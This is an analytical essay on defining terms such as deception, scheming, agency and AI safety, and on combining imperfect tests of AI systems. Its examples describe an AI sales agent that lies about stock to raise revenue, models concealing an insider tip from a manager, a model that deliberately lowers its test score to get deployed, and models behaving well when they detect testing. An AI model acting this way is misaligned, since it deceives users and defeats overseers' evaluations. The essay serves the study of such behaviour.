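The behavioural definition can't be applied to a single sentence, so the company looks for a pattern. The agent claimed a shortage in 3,000 of 10,000 chats about well-stocked products, compared with about 100 in 10,000 before the revenue training. It hardly ever makes the opposite mistake of saying stock is plentiful when it is low. If customers believed these claims, the agent deceives by this definition, and the company can conclude this without knowing anything about how the agent works inside.

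The intention-and-belief definition requires the company to know how the agent and the customer would behave in other circumstances. The customer would have waited if they had known there were 340 tents. The agent accepts an order for 50 tents without complaint, so it doesn't act as though there were only two. To test the agent's intention, the company could make the sale certain and see whether the agent still claims a shortage. However, Sahbane and colleagues treat an agent as something that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects, and a finished chatbot may keep an old habit after the reason for it has gone. Strictly, the company would have to retrain the agent in a setting where customers always buy and see whether it learns to be honest.

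Under Shkolnikov's approach, the company would ignore the agent's own explanation that it wanted to create urgency. It would check whether the agent ranked the false answer above the true one, and whether it makes fewer false claims to customers who already know how much stock there is. If both are true, the company has good evidence of deceit, even though the shop gave the agent the goal of revenue. It still wouldn't know whether the agent worked out the trick during training or copied it from the many sales scripts on the internet.

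The definitions agree on this version of the case, but small changes separate them.

| What happened | Behavioural | Intention and belief | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has the right figure, prefers the false one, and gives it only where it wins sales | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceit, origin of the strategy unknown |
| The agent ranks the truth first, but random selection produces the false claim in one chat in five, a rate that revenue training raised | Deceptive | Deceptive, if that rate persists because it sells more | No deceit |
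| The stock record is out of date and wrongly shows two tents | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | No deceit |
| The agent learned to read an out-of-date record because doing so raised sales | Deceptive | Not deceptive, since the agent acts as though the figure were right | No deceit |

Shkolnikov's ranking check can miss lies when an agent chooses its answers at random. A good poker player bluffs only some of the time, because opponents soon learn to call someone who always bluffs. A program that bluffs at random in one hand out of five ranks honest play first and still profits from the bluffs. Similarly, an agent that lied in every chat might draw enough complaints to reduce revenue, so training could settle on one lie in five. The company would learn more by checking whether training on revenue had raised the rate of false claims than by checking which answer the agent ranked first.

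The out-of-date record is a problem for the other side. The company hoped to find agents that have learned to avoid accurate information, and only the behavioural definition covers them.

### Scoring the definitions

Carnap's criteria give the following rough grades for the company's purpose. Another reader could reasonably move some of them up or down a step.

| Criterion | Behavioural | Intention and belief | Causal |
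|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Medium: drops intention and includes repeated myths | High: keeps intention and false belief, in a thin behavioural sense | High: keeps the intent to mislead |
| Exactness | Low: leaves "systematic" and "as a means to" open | High: defines every condition formally | Medium: precise checks, but no definition of what a system "knows" |
| Fruitfulness | Medium: groups systems that pose similar risks | Medium: supports a training method, so far in toy games | Medium: separates causes by experiment, so far in two models |
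| Simplicity | High | Medium | Low |

The behavioural definition is easy to apply but groups together behaviours with different causes. A chatbot that repeats a myth about knuckle cracking may need better training data, while one that invents shortages needs a different reward. Shkolnikov similarly accepts the definition for classifying risks but finds it too coarse to explain why a model misled someone. Park and colleagues could fairly reply that they never offered it as an explanation.

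The intention-and-belief definition is exact enough that Sahbane and colleagues could turn it into a program that checks whether a policy is deceptive. They used the program during training to reject any policy that failed, and the agent learned the best honest policy in both of their test games. They also tested a cruder method that removes the agent's influence over the other player's decision. It worked in the signalling game too, but in the other game the agent could score only by passing on useful information, so without any influence it learned nothing.

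However, the checking program examines every possible situation. With 20 independent yes-or-no facts there are about a million situations, and with 30 there are about a billion. The researchers accept that larger problems might require checking a random sample, which would no longer guarantee that the policy is honest.

On these grades, the intention-and-belief definition is the best explication of the three, mostly because readers can work out exactly what it implies and object to it. The company could then repair it by adding a clause about information that an agent has learned to avoid, though this would make the definition less simple. But if the company can't run the necessary tests on a real chatbot, the behavioural definition will be more useful.

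### From a definition to a measurement

Even an exact definition doesn't specify what to count. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) divides the remaining work into two phases. The first goes from a concept, such as fairness, to a conception, a specific interpretation of it. To choose a conception well, one asks what the concept is for in that setting. The second goes from the conception to a metric by identifying the attributes that matter and deciding how to weight them.

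For example, a bank that uses AI to approve loans could aim for equal approval rates across groups or for equal false positive rates. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, equal approval rates sometimes led the bank to lend members of a disadvantaged group money that they couldn't repay, and the defaults left them worse off than if they had been refused. If fairness here is meant to protect people's finances, this is a reason to prefer equal false positive rates, and nobody could have found it by comparing the two formulas.

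Suppose the company cares most about whether the sales agent exploits customers' ignorance. It could run 1,000 test chats in which the customer can't see the stock figure and 1,000 in which the customer can. If the agent falsely claims a shortage in 300 of the first set and 60 of the second, the difference is 24 percentage points. The company still has to decide on the wording of the chats, the settings for random selection, how to grade vague answers, and how large a difference calls for action.

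Shkolnikov's experiments suggest how much such details matter. In one, a language model plays a trader who has received a tip about a merger, traded on it, and now has to report to a manager. Shkolnikov measured how strongly the model favoured concealing the tip. When the manager didn't already know about the tip, this preference was 33 percentage points higher in Google's Gemma and 13 points higher in Alibaba's Qwen than when the manager did. These figures are averages over two wordings of the question. The effects were 59 and 25 points with positively worded questions, but only 8 points and 1 point with negatively worded ones. Both models would therefore meet a threshold of 10 points under the positive wording, and neither would under the negative wording.

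Part of the effect may have another explanation. When the model reads that the manager knows about the tip, it also reads again that the trader received it, and this reminder may make its answer more truthful. A follow-up experiment on the wording was inconclusive. The shop could have the same problem if the page that shows customers the stock figure also reminds the agent of it. To separate the two explanations, the company could remind the agent of the figure in every chat and vary only what the customer sees.

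Settings for random selection also matter. In another experiment, Shkolnikov gave the models a factual record and asked about its contents. The software left a false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma but only 31 of 480 for Qwen, so simply counting false answers would partly measure the software. Researchers establish validity through checks like these, and an exact definition makes the checks easier to design because it specifies which explanations to exclude.

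### What should "AI safety" cover?

Conceptual engineers add moral and political purposes to the explanatory and practical ones discussed so far. The philosopher David Chalmers describes their work as designing, implementing and evaluating concepts, and Herman Cappelen speaks more broadly of improving "representational devices". In her version, ameliorative analysis, Sally Haslanger first asks which legitimate purposes a concept could serve, then develops a concept that serves them. She asked, for example, which concepts of race and gender would help people pursue social justice.

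*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies this approach to the term "AI safety" itself. It argues that a research project should count as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This Safety Conception covers work on biased hiring software and invasions of privacy, as well as on AI-assisted terrorism and systems that escape human control.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini borrow Haslanger's distinction between a manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, and an operative one, which determines how they actually apply a word. Many AI safety researchers would accept the broad definition if someone read it to them. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that in practice these researchers often treat the field as being about catastrophes caused by future systems (the Catastrophic Conception) or as a branch of safety engineering (the Engineering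 Conception). They quote Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which first defines the field by harmful consequences in general and then describes it as particularly concerned with existential risks.

They argue that a good concept of AI safety should explain why the field's central research programmes belong together, and should help to reduce harm from AI. They claim that the broad definition does both better.

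Their explanatory argument is that much of the field's technical work has no special connection with catastrophe. Researchers who study how models process information, or how to make them resist malicious inputs, mostly experiment on existing systems. Some small and large harms also share a cause. A language model can produce hate speech and explain how to build a bomb because its training text contained both. The Engineering Conception fails for a different reason. It excludes philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, which is central to the field but isn't engineering.

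This is a convincing case against the two narrower definitions, but it is less clear that the broad one explains much. Work on privacy and work on power-seeking share an aim, but arguably so do vaccination and road safety, which nobody studies as a single science. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that, under the Catastrophic Conception, two papers could report similar experiments and only the one that mentioned future systems would count as safety research. Their own broad definition has a similar problem because it depends on what a project aims at. If one team studies a model's inner workings to prevent harm and another runs the same experiments to sell a better product, only the first team's work would count as AI safety.

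For their practical argument, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imagined research communities. In the first, funders rank projects purely by how much harm they expect each to prevent, and governments consult experts on the same basis. In the other two, funders automatically favour work on future catastrophes or work that uses engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the first community will prevent the most harm, because the restrictions in the other two exclude some effective projects.

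An obvious worry is that research on catastrophes would get less support. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. They argue that funders in the first community will still choose it if it prevents more harm than other work, and that favouring it otherwise makes people less safe.

The reply works for funders who can make the comparison. Suppose one project would spare 1,000 people serious harm from biased software, and another would cut the chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people by 1 in 10,000. The second project would prevent 10,000 deaths in expectation, but only 100 if the true reduction is 1 in a million. A committee that can't tell which estimate is right may well choose the project whose results it can check. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that work on existing systems is much easier to assess. A separate budget for catastrophic risks might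 then prevent more harm than open competition, even though it restricts the funders' choice.

They have shown that perfect ranking by harm prevented would be a good policy, which is nearly true by definition, but not that adopting the broad definition would bring it about. Their warning about "safety-washing" likewise doesn't show that the broad definition would help. A company that defines safety as the prevention of future catastrophes can talk about it while resisting rules on present harms, but under the broad definition, a company could advertise its filter for rude language as safety work and neglect the catastrophes. Evidence on how funders and companies behave under each definition might settle the matter, but they don't provide any.

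### Does a new concept change the subject?

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. On this view, someone who wonders what deception is gains nothing from a formula about policies in a signalling game.

Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from his work on scientific evidence. Scientists say that data "confirm" a theory. Carl Hempel found that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together implied the absurd conclusion that every statement confirms every other. Carnap traced the problem to two meanings of "confirm". Evidence may make a theory likely to be true, or only more likely than before. A medical test that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1 to 10 per cent confirms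 the disease in the second sense but not in the first. Some of Hempel's assumptions held for one sense and some for the other, so the paradox disappeared once Carnap separated the two senses.

Not every question goes away like this. Suppose the shop announces that its agent is "not deceptive" because it ranks the truth first, although it invents a shortage in every fifth chat. Customers wanted to know whether they could trust the agent, and the shop has used the same word to answer a different question. Strawson's charge is fair here. The new concept also fails Carnap's own criterion of similarity, because it doesn't serve the purpose for which customers needed the old one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want to avoid changing the subject, so they look for a concept of AI safety that stays close enough to existing usage but still allows some surprising verdicts.

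Carnap also rejected the idea that everyday language has special authority. People learned their present language by historical accident, and precise terms grew out of it gradually, with no sharp boundary between everyday and precise language. This is a good defence of changing what words mean, but not of using the new meaning with people who know only the old one.

### Getting people to use the new definition

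A better definition achieves little if nobody adopts it, and Chalmers regards implementation as perhaps the hardest part of conceptual engineering. The scientific concept of temperature, Carnap's example, spread along with thermometers, which gave people a reason to use it. Astronomers had an international body with the authority to redefine "planet". Researchers who study deception in AI have neither a standard instrument nor such a body.

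So far, new definitions have mostly added to the existing ones rather than replaced them. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) sets out the definitions of Park, Ward and their colleagues, and that of Verma and colleagues, who describe deception as a probabilistic departure from factual truth that serves a goal. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues then add their own, which requires an output to misrepresent reality, appear strategically misleading and lack transparency, for example by not acknowledging uncertainty. They follow the behavioural approach, yet their definition and that of Park and colleagues could still classify a confident, misleading statement differently if it is literally true. Each of these definitions may improve on ordinary usage, but having several makes results harder to compare.

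Agreeing on a new definition isn't enough to change how people use a term. If Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right, AI safety researchers already state the broad definition but apply a narrower concept when they organise conferences and fund research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear in the same journals and conferences, and they want AI companies to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams. This makes sense because people are more likely to change how they use a word if their daily work depends on the new meaning. But it also means that adopting a new definition requires reorganising the institutions built around the old one.

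### When explanatory and moral aims conflict

A concept that helps scientists may work badly for moral purposes. Veit and Browning (2026), in *Two Kinds of Conceptual Engineering*, distinguish naturalist engineering, which improves a concept for science, from moral engineering, which improves it for ethical, social or political ends. Both use the same methods but have different standards of success.

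Animal welfare is a test case for the distinction. For science, a concept of welfare should be measurable and fundamental, meaning that it doesn't merely stand in for something else. For ethics, it should pick out something that matters morally and help identify which creatures deserve moral concern. People who dispute whether farmers should keep pigs in sow stalls often believe they disagree about the facts of welfare, when they are measuring different things.

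Scientists at first understood animal welfare mostly as physical health. Health is easy to measure, but bad health seems to matter mainly because it makes an animal feel bad, and plants and microbes can be healthy too. The public tends to prefer defining welfare as a natural life. Veit and Browning think this definition does poorly on both sets of standards, because nobody has a clear way to measure naturalness or a good account of why it matters. Zoo visitors, for instance, like to see monkeys on naturalistic islands, though cages often give the animals more to climb on.

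Two other concepts of welfare do better. One defines welfare as the balance of good and bad experiences, which clearly matters morally. Some scientists doubt that anyone can measure this balance, but Veit and Browning reply that experiences have detectable effects on behaviour and physiology. The other defines welfare as getting what one prefers, which scientists can study by offering animals choices and seeing how hard they will work for each option. Veit and Browning conclude that a concept which meets both sets of standards has the stronger claim, especially where science informs moral decisions.

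A more exact definition isn't always available. Veit and Browning cite the philosopher Ian Hacking on "child abuse", which began as the narrowly defined "battered child syndrome" and grew to include many more kinds of mistreatment. The wider concept helped to change moral attitudes but was harder for scientists to generalise about. "Deception" may be widening in the same way. Counting sycophancy as deception draws attention to a real harm, since a misled user is just as badly off if the chatbot didn't intend to mislead. But a researcher looking for the cause of invented shortages would do better to study them separately from sycophancy.

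Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't have to choose between their two purposes, understanding and safety, because they find the broad definition of AI safety best for both. If a separate field for catastrophic risks turned out to prevent more harm, a different definition would suit each purpose, and they would need a way to weigh understanding against safety. Carnap's criteria wouldn't provide one, since none of them measures how much harm a concept prevents.

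### Fruitful for what laws?

Carnap's standard examples come from sciences with many general laws. "Piscis" succeeded because zoologists could make many general statements that were true of everything in the class. It is hard to judge a definition of deception in the same way, because there are few established laws about when language models mislead people.

Even plausible generalisations about how models behave can fail. Shkolnikov tested models playing a profit-seeking trader with an insider tip, in one situation where concealing the tip protected the profits and another where it forfeited them. With positively worded questions, telling Gemma to maximise returns increased its preference for concealment by 12 percentage points in the first situation, but also by 3 points in the second, where a profit-seeking trader would be expected to conceal less. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points.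 The result is exploratory, partly because checks suggested that the models hadn't reliably registered which choice would cost money. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model will follow its assigned goal consistently.

The lack of laws weakens any claim, including the grades above, that one definition of deception has already proved fruitful. Explication can still be worthwhile. Thermometers were useful long before kinetic theory explained their readings, and a definition of deception can likewise be useful if it helps researchers make modest predictions.

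The shop could test this. Suppose it has 100 sales agents and labels each as deceptive or not, first by the behavioural definition and then by the intention-and-belief definition. It then checks which agents also lie about delivery dates, which played no part in the labelling. Suppose that under one definition, 80 per cent of the agents labelled deceptive lie about delivery dates, compared with 10 per cent of the rest, while under the other the figures are 45 and 35 per cent. The definition with the larger gap is far more fruitful for this purpose. The result might not hold for agents trained in another way, so the company would have to repeat the comparison whenever it changed its training.

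## What does it mean to keep several definitions on purpose?

A comparison like the shop's may have no overall winner. One definition of deception might better predict lies about delivery dates, and the other might better predict which customers will ask for their money back. The shop could then keep both, as long as readers of a report on a sales agent can tell which definition its author used.

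### What happens to the word

One way to do this is to keep the word and give it a separate definition for each purpose. The shop's engineers might call an agent deceptive if training it for revenue raised its rate of false claims, while the complaints department might call it deceptive if customers bought things because of those claims. Each group would add a label to the word, such as "deceptive (training)" or "deceptive (sales)". The three ideals that Jha and colleagues distinguish could all keep the name "alignment" in this way.

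Another option is to drop the word and use several new ones. The shop would count "false stock claims" and "regretted purchases", and nobody would have to decide which agents were deceptive. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) recounts similar advice from the computer scientist Drew McDermott in 1976. Programmers were giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND, and so assuming what they had to prove. McDermott suggested using a meaningless name such as G0034 and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that the program understood something. New words avoid misleading associations but also lose useful ones. A lawyer applying a ban on deceptive selling would have to work out which of the shop's new terms was relevant.

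We can also keep the word for a whole family of related concepts. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was "game". Chess, football and patience resemble one another in various ways, though perhaps no single feature is common to all games. *Pluralist conceptual engineering* (2025) builds on Wittgenstein's ideas and offers this approach as an alternative to replacing concepts with better ones. It argues that the approach avoids changing the subject, and that a family's central example can shift over time, which allows the family to include new members.

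A deliberate lie might be the central example of "deception", with invented shortages and sycophancy as less central ones. Keeping these related senses weakens Strawson's objection to explication, because the ordinary concept remains among them. But a researcher who reports that 30 per cent of agents are deceptive still has to specify which sense they used.

Someone who keeps several definitions can still reject others. In *Working Memory Is as Working Memory Does* (2024), Gomez-Lavin argues that many different mechanisms make up working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and work with it. He charts the rival accounts by their theoretical commitments to identify those that don't fit the evidence.

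### Several correct definitions, or several for now?

Two people can use several definitions of intelligence and disagree about why. One may believe that intelligence is a single thing that nobody can measure properly yet, so a set of partial measures is the best available. The other may believe that the word covers several abilities, and that even perfect measurements would show more than one.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes the two views behind this disagreement. Realists hold that one universal process constitutes intelligence in every system, and that scientists can discover it and use it to rank systems. Pluralists deny all of this. Many researchers are somewhere in between, and someone can believe in one universal process but test each domain separately because a universal measure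 isn't feasible yet.

A definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 makes the realist's commitment clear. They define the intelligence of an agent π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi$$

Here E is the set of environments the agent might face, V is how well the agent does in environment μ, and w is the weight of that environment. In an invented case with only two environments, system A scores 0.9 at mathematics and 0.3 at navigation, while system B scores 0.5 and 0.8. With equal weights, B is more intelligent (0.65 against 0.60), but if mathematics gets 70 per cent of the weight, A is more intelligent (0.72 against 0.59). A realist has to believe that some weights are in fact better than others, while a pluralist can say that the total mostly reflects the priorities of whoever chose the weights.

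The evidence from biology is suggestive but doesn't settle the question. Desert ants find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. This works on featureless ground but would work poorly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. Pluralists conclude that there is no best way to navigate, and realists reply that both methods are approximate solutions to one problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Evidence from mental tests doesn't settle the question either. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a single factor, *g*, which realists treat as a real capacity and pluralists treat as a convenient statistic.

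How long to keep several definitions depends on the reason for keeping them. Someone who keeps several only for now should specify what evidence would lead them to drop one, and check for it from time to time. But if they think several are correct, they have no reason to expect the number to shrink.

It makes sense to keep some definitions of "scheming" separate permanently and others only for now. A model that deceives people when instructed to may not do so unprompted, so better tests won't remove the need to define these separately. But researchers who stage scenarios and those who search posts on X are looking for the same tendency, so their results should converge as the methods improve.

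Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that under strict pluralism, where every cognitive strategy that works in its own environment counts as intelligent, the word "intelligent" no longer distinguishes anything. Researchers would do better to ask how efficient a system is, or how dangerous it is to others. A regulator can already test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and it doesn't have to decide first whether intelligence is one thing or many.

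### Can people state their disagreement without the word?

Before adding labels, it helps to know whether people mean different things. Chalmers offers a way to find out in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means.

His best-known example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, keeping it between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

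Chalmers's method is to ban the disputed word and see whether the parties can state part of their original disagreement without it. If so, they can discuss that instead; if not, the dispute was probably verbal. For instance, people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about its size, its orbit and everything else astronomers can observe.

This method suits the mathematics experiment by Meinke and colleagues, in which the model lowered its score after learning that a high one would prevent its deployment. Suppose one researcher calls this scheming and another doesn't. If they set the word aside, they may agree that the model failed on purpose and that the experimenters supplied both the goal and the reason to fail. If they agree about everything else too, their dispute was verbal. But they may discover that only one of them expects the model to underperform even when nobody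 gives it a goal. That is a real disagreement, which they could test with an experiment.

Chalmers recommends subscripts for questions of the form "What is X?" If one philosopher defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants, and another as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices, they can call these freedom₁ and freedom₂. They can then ask whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, and may find they agree. Scheming₁, scheming₂ and scheming₃ would work the same way, though "instructed", "oblique" and "unprompted" are easier to remember.

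Chalmers argues that when people agree about all the other facts, a remaining disagreement about which of the two concepts is *really* freedom matters only if they care about language itself. He would rather ask what roles a concept should play and what could play them. Because different concepts usually fill different roles, he considers pluralism the default for most philosophical terms.

He makes an exception for cases where something important depends on the word, as in laws and contracts. While OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied valuable rights to AGI, the companies could not have ended a dispute over the term by distinguishing AGI₁ from AGI₂, because they would still have had to decide which one the contract referred to. Words such as "torture" also carry a moral judgement, as "deceptive" surely does, so what people call an act affects how they treat it.

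Agreement can be merely verbal too. If two companies announce that their models don't scheme, they may have tested for different things. This is harder to notice than a verbal dispute, because people who seem to agree have little reason to ask each other what they mean.

### A map of "agency"

Chalmers's method suits two people in conversation, but a research field may have thousands of papers. *"Dirty concepts" in AI alignment discourses* summarises a talk in which Gomez-Lavin proposed mapping the operational definitions used across a wide range of articles on working memory. He had noticed that psychologists often begin a paper with a rich concept that tacitly includes ideas such as volition, then measure something much narrower. He calls such concepts "dirty concepts". He wants researchers to keep track of the different meanings, not to stop using the concepts or agree on one definition.

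The post applies this to "agency", which alignment researchers sometimes use as in reinforcement learning, sometimes as in biology, and sometimes as in psychology or the philosophy of mind. Part of a map might look like the table below. Most of its definitions come from LaCroix and colleagues, and the causal one comes from Sahbane and colleagues. The verdicts are only illustrative.

| Sense of "agent" | What a system needs | A chatbot that answers one question | The same chatbot in a loop with tools |
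|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | A program that turns inputs into outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Commercial | A control loop with memory, tools and a way to select tasks | No | Yes |
| Causal | It would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects | Perhaps only during training | Perhaps, within a task |
| Philosophical | Autonomy, goals and the ability to deliberate | Disputed | Disputed |

Such a map can reveal gaps in an argument. Someone might reason that agents resist being switched off, that this chatbot is an agent, and that it will therefore resist being switched off. The first claim is plausible for agents in the philosophical sense, but the chatbot may be an agent only in the commercial sense. The argument also needs the premise that running a model in a loop with tools gives it goals of the relevant kind. This may be true, and researchers can test it, but they are less likely to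 do so if they use one word for both senses.

A commenter on *“Dirty concepts” in AI alignment discourses* recommends that papers specify which implications of a term they depend on, either in the text or by citing a shared document. The commenter's example is the RFC series, in which engineers publish internet standards. Many RFCs cite a single document that defines how strictly to interpret words such as "must" and "should".

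A map also needs a rule for when two definitions count as one. If every change in a prompt's wording got its own entry, the map would be as unmanageable as Hempel feared. One could treat two definitions as the same until somebody finds a case where they give different answers. The post only starts a list of terms that need mapping, including "deception", "planning" and "autonomy", so it isn't evidence that a full map would be worth the work.

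### Why keep more than one?

Different people need different distinctions. An engineer who wants to retrain the sales agent needs to know what caused its false claims, while an official enforcing consumer law mainly wants to know how many people the claims misled. A single definition would have to leave out one of these concerns or mix them together.

Agreeing on a definition early can also entrench a mistake. Psychonomic Society's *#whatWM? e pluribus unum* points out that definitions of working memory depend on theories. One comes directly from Baddeley and Hitch's classic theory, and even the most generic one assumes that working memory has limited capacity and holds information only briefly. If psychologists had imposed a single definition, they would have imposed its assumptions too. Similarly, a field that had settled early on Shkolnikov's ranking check would have missed models that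 bluff at random.

Until researchers settle on one definition, they can't easily compare their results. They can reduce this problem by keeping full records. METR could calculate three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because it knew which runs involved cheating. If it had saved only the passes and failures under its standard rule, it could not have calculated the other two.

Finally, a finding that holds under several definitions is better supported, both because it doesn't depend on a choice that other people might reject and because tests with different weaknesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. For example, if training sales agents to increase revenue makes them more deceptive by every definition in use, the shop can act on the result without settling which definition is best.

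A researcher might start by giving the claim about revenue training a 10 per cent chance of being true. Each test has an 80 per cent chance of showing an increase in deception if the claim is true, and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. One positive result multiplies the odds by four and raises the probability to about 31 per cent. Three positive results from independent tests multiply the odds by 64 (4 × 4 × 4) and raise it to about 88 per cent. But if the tests always err together, the extra results add nothing and the probability stays at about 31 per cent.

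Overlapping definitions can make evidence look stronger than it is. A model that deceives somebody unprompted satisfies all three readings of "scheming", but this is still only one observation. Disagreement between definitions is also informative. In Shkolnikov's trading experiment, two wordings of the question gave very different results, which is a good reason to distrust a conclusion based on either one alone.

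### What if the tests disagree?

A regulator that has to approve or block a model needs a single answer, so someone must decide how to combine the verdicts from different definitions. For example, three tests for the same danger might each miss 20 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flag 10 per cent of safe ones, with independent errors.

If one flag is enough, the regulator misses a dangerous system only when all three tests miss it, which happens in 0.8 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But it also flags 27.1 per cent of safe systems, because only 72.9 per cent pass all three tests (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If all three tests must flag a system, the regulator flags only 0.1 per cent of safe systems (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) but misses 48.8 per cent of dangerous ones, because all three tests flag only 51.2 per cent of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

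Under majority rule, a dangerous system escapes if at least two tests miss it:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

The same calculation for safe systems, with 0.1 and 0.9 in place of 0.2 and 0.8, gives 2.8 per cent. If the errors are independent, majority rule therefore does better than any single test on both counts.

Real tests often make the same errors. In the middle column below, the three tests give the same result as each other for half of all systems and err independently on the rest, so the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Each entry gives the share of dangerous systems missed, followed by the share of safe systems flagged.

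| Rule | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test flags | 0.8% / 27.1% | 10.4% / 18.6% | 20% / 10% |
| At least two flag | 10.4% / 2.8% | 15.2% / 6.4% | 20% / 10% |
| All three flag | 48.8% / 0.1% | 34.4% / 5.1% | 20% / 10% |

Shared errors hurt each of the two extreme rules where it was strongest. Compared with the case without shared errors, the regulator misses 13 times as many dangerous systems if any one flag counts, and flags about 50 times as many safe systems if all three tests must agree. The first rule also flags somewhat fewer safe systems and the second misses somewhat fewer dangerous ones, but majority rule makes more of both errors.

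Tests of deception could easily share errors, since a model that recognises when it is being tested might behave well in all of them. Researchers could estimate the overlap by running the tests on models deliberately trained to deceive. If each test misses 20 in 100 of these models and the errors are independent, about 4 in 100 should get past both of any two tests. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 12 in 100 should.

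The best rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If 100 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, acting on any single flag is best when missing a dangerous system is more than about 23 times as bad as flagging a safe one. Majority rule is best when that ratio is between about 0.6 and 23. Requiring all three flags is best only below about 0.6, when false alarms are considerably worse than misses. In this example, a correlation of 0.5 doesn't change these break-even points, but it halves the difference the choice of rule makes.

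All of this assumes that the tests all measure the same danger. Instructed and unprompted scheming are different, so a model can show one without the other even if every test is perfect. It may then be better to keep the verdicts separate and respond to each differently. For example, a company could limit who may instruct a model that schemes on request, but this wouldn't help with one that schemes unprompted.

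### Choosing the flattering definition

Having several definitions makes it easier to choose one after seeing the results. If a company runs all three tests and publishes only one that cleared its model, the model in effect fails only when all three flag a problem. If each test misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and the errors are independent, the company could publish a genuine clean result for 48.8 per cent of dangerous models.

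The remedy is for the company to name its definitions before testing and publish the verdict under each one, so that readers can apply whatever rule they prefer. This works only if outsiders can find out which tests the company ran, so a promise to disclose everything isn't enough. A single definition has a similar weakness if an interested party decides when it applies, as OpenAI's board could under the 2019 contract.

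### When ambiguity is good publicity

Some people benefit from leaving their definition unclear. LaCroix and colleagues distinguish innocent polysemy, the ordinary fact that words have several related meanings, from strategic polysemy, in which ambiguity gives the speaker an advantage. They coin "glosslighting" for using a technical term in a way that evokes its familiar meaning while leaving the speaker free to fall back on the narrow technical meaning. The speaker doesn't have to intend this, as long as people will predictably misunderstand the term and institutions reward its use.

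One of their examples is the paper that popularised chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before answering. The paper leaves open whether the model is "actually 'reasoning'", but its title states that the method "elicits reasoning".

LaCroix and colleagues raise a serious objection to relying on labels. They argue that caveats and footnotes don't prevent the harm once a word reaches the public, and few journalists will look up a definition in a paper's methods section. But people can retreat to a narrow meaning only if their original claim was vague. A company that advertises "no unprompted scheming in 200 staged scenarios" has already committed itself to the narrow claim. The label therefore has to appear in the headline as well as in the paper, though headline writers have good reason to leave it out.

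LaCroix and colleagues also suggest literal descriptions for researchers to use with the public. They describe "scheming" as "goal-conditioned text produced under certain prompts or incentives". This avoids suggesting a human schemer, but it would also cover a mathematics tutor that gives correct answers because its prompt asks it to help. The description omits the concealment that worried people. LaCroix and colleagues offer these descriptions as an aid, not a fixed glossary. They support their case with examples and argument but don't measure how readers understand the terms, so it is hard to know how often the familiar words mislead people.

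### How "safety" came to cover more

A meaning can also widen without anyone deciding to change it. The psychologist Nick Haslam calls the gradual widening of harm-related concepts "concept creep". "Bullying", for example, once meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. It widened horizontally, to new situations such as shunning a colleague at work, and vertically, to milder acts, such as those that were neither intentional nor repeated.

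*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that the meaning of "safety" has widened in AI. It starts from safety engineering, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. It finds that in AI the concept has spread horizontally to systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically from injury and severe psychological damage to emotional wellbeing.

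They don't judge whether this is progress overall. A wider concept encourages developers to consider more ways a system can do harm, and to be explicit about which harms they have dealt with. But the word "safety" can become too broad to be useful. John Tasioulas, who directs an AI ethics institute at Oxford, complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI summit stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Companies can also present general improvements in a model as progress on safety.

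The evidence is weaker than the term "creep" suggests. Fearnley and Habli compare an engineering definition with recent statements about AI, which shows that people working on AI use a wider concept than engineers traditionally did. Showing that the same people gradually widened their usage would require tracking it over time. Existential risk is also an odd example of a new kind of harm, since killing everyone would harm human health. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of humanity's ability to create a worthwhile future.

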